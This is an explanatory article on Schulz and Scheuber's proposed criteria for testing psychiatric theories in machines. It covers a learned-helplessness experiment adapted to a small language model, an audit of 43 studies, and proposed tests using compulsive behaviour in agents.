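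An experiment on the brain separated the two theories after decades of behavioural experiments had failed to. According to the second theory, being able to end the shocks suppresses passivity through a region at the front of the brain. Amat and colleagues (2005) silenced this region in rats while the rats learned to end shocks by turning a wheel. If helplessness came from learning that actions make no difference, these rats should not have become passive, since their actions worked. They did learn to turn the wheel, but in a new escape task the next day they were as passive as rats that had never had any control. Maier and Seligman later accepted that passivity is the default and that animals learn control, not helplessness.

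Schulz and Scheuber want the same kind of evidence from machines. Under the correspondence criterion, researchers must name a theory and its rivals, find an intervention for which the theories predict different results, and check that a model could not have predicted the result from text. A match would show that the process the theory describes is enough to produce the behaviour in that machine. Researchers would still need to study people to find out whether they work the same way.

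In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) adapted the dog experiment to a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. This removed a weakness of the original, since two copies of a model start out identical, unlike two dogs. In each round of a text game, a copy chose A or B twice. For one copy in each pair, choosing B and then A usually earned a reward, and other choices seldom did. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it chose. Both copies then learned a new task. In all eight pairs, the copy that had controlled its rewards learned faster, although both ended up about equally good at the task.

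The copies with control had also practised the rewarded answer far more, which could explain much of their advantage. Schulz ran a second experiment in which both copies in each pair trained on identical answers, written in advance, and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on the answers. In all 16 pairs, that copy learned a new task faster, with an average advantage of 8.7 percentage points early in training.

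This resembles the dog experiment more in design than in result. In the first experiment, copies without control learned about as fast as copies that had received no reward training, so lacking control did them little harm. Having control helped the other copies learn faster. This result fits the later theory of helplessness better than the original one, but only partly. The dogs without control did worse than dogs that had never been shocked, which the later theory attributes to a stress response that language models do not have. Schulz suggests that the models show a separate benefit of control, which researchers have yet to look for in animals.

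It is also uncertain whether control itself matters, because rewards that depend on the answers push the weights in one consistent direction, and Schulz says this alone might speed up later learning. The study also had no told copy, so Schulz and Scheuber class its result as untested against the extrapolation explanation, although one of them ran the study.

### An audit of 43 studies

Schulz and Scheuber applied their criteria to 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce comparable states in them. A language model rated the studies, and a second model agreed with its overall classification of 41 of them, but no human rater has checked the results.

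Most of the studies compared the machine with an identical copy, and 11 fully met the cause criterion. None ran a test that ruled out extrapolation from training text, because none used a forecast or a told copy. In 13 studies, the data supported an alternative explanation, usually because an instruction or a description alone produced at least part of the effect.

Only three studies tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, and none was conclusive. One compared two theories of disorganised speech in psychosis and found that neither matched the results by itself. Another compared theories of depression by counting symptoms afterwards, without first working out what each theory predicted. The third was Schulz's own experiment with paired copies.

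These ratings describe the experiments rather than the machines. The audit classed 27 states as untested, meaning nobody has yet done the experiment that could distinguish them from extrapolation. A forecast or a told copy could change any of these classifications. Extrapolation did not apply to another nine states, because either the machine had never trained on text or the researchers had altered its internal activity while keeping the text the same.

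Like rats, agents that have never trained on text are useful because they cannot have learned from a book how a helpless or anxious creature behaves. Nikishin and colleagues studied agents that relied too heavily on their earliest experiences and then learned poorly. These agents cannot have been imitating anyone, but the study did not test a theory of a human disorder. Another study described agents as helpless after they became trapped among punishing outcomes, but it compared them with agents of other designs, not with identical agents that had avoided the trap.

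Schulz and Scheuber outline a better test, using compulsive behaviour. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may repeat a pointless action because they have a weak grasp of what it achieves, or because a habit has become too strong. Researchers could train an agent to earn a reward, make the reward worthless, and see whether the agent continues. They could then silence the part of its network that links the cue directly to the action. The agent should stop if habit is the cause, but carry on if it hasn't learned what its actions achieve. Its input would stay the same, so extrapolation from that input could not explain the difference. Current language models are poorly suited to this experiment because their networks rarely have separate parts for habits and planning.

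Researchers could also give the same history of rewards to a language model and to an agent that has never trained on language. If only the language model changed, the change might come from a persona, although the two systems would also differ in other ways. If both changed in the same way, the agent, at least, could not have learned its response from a description of a patient.
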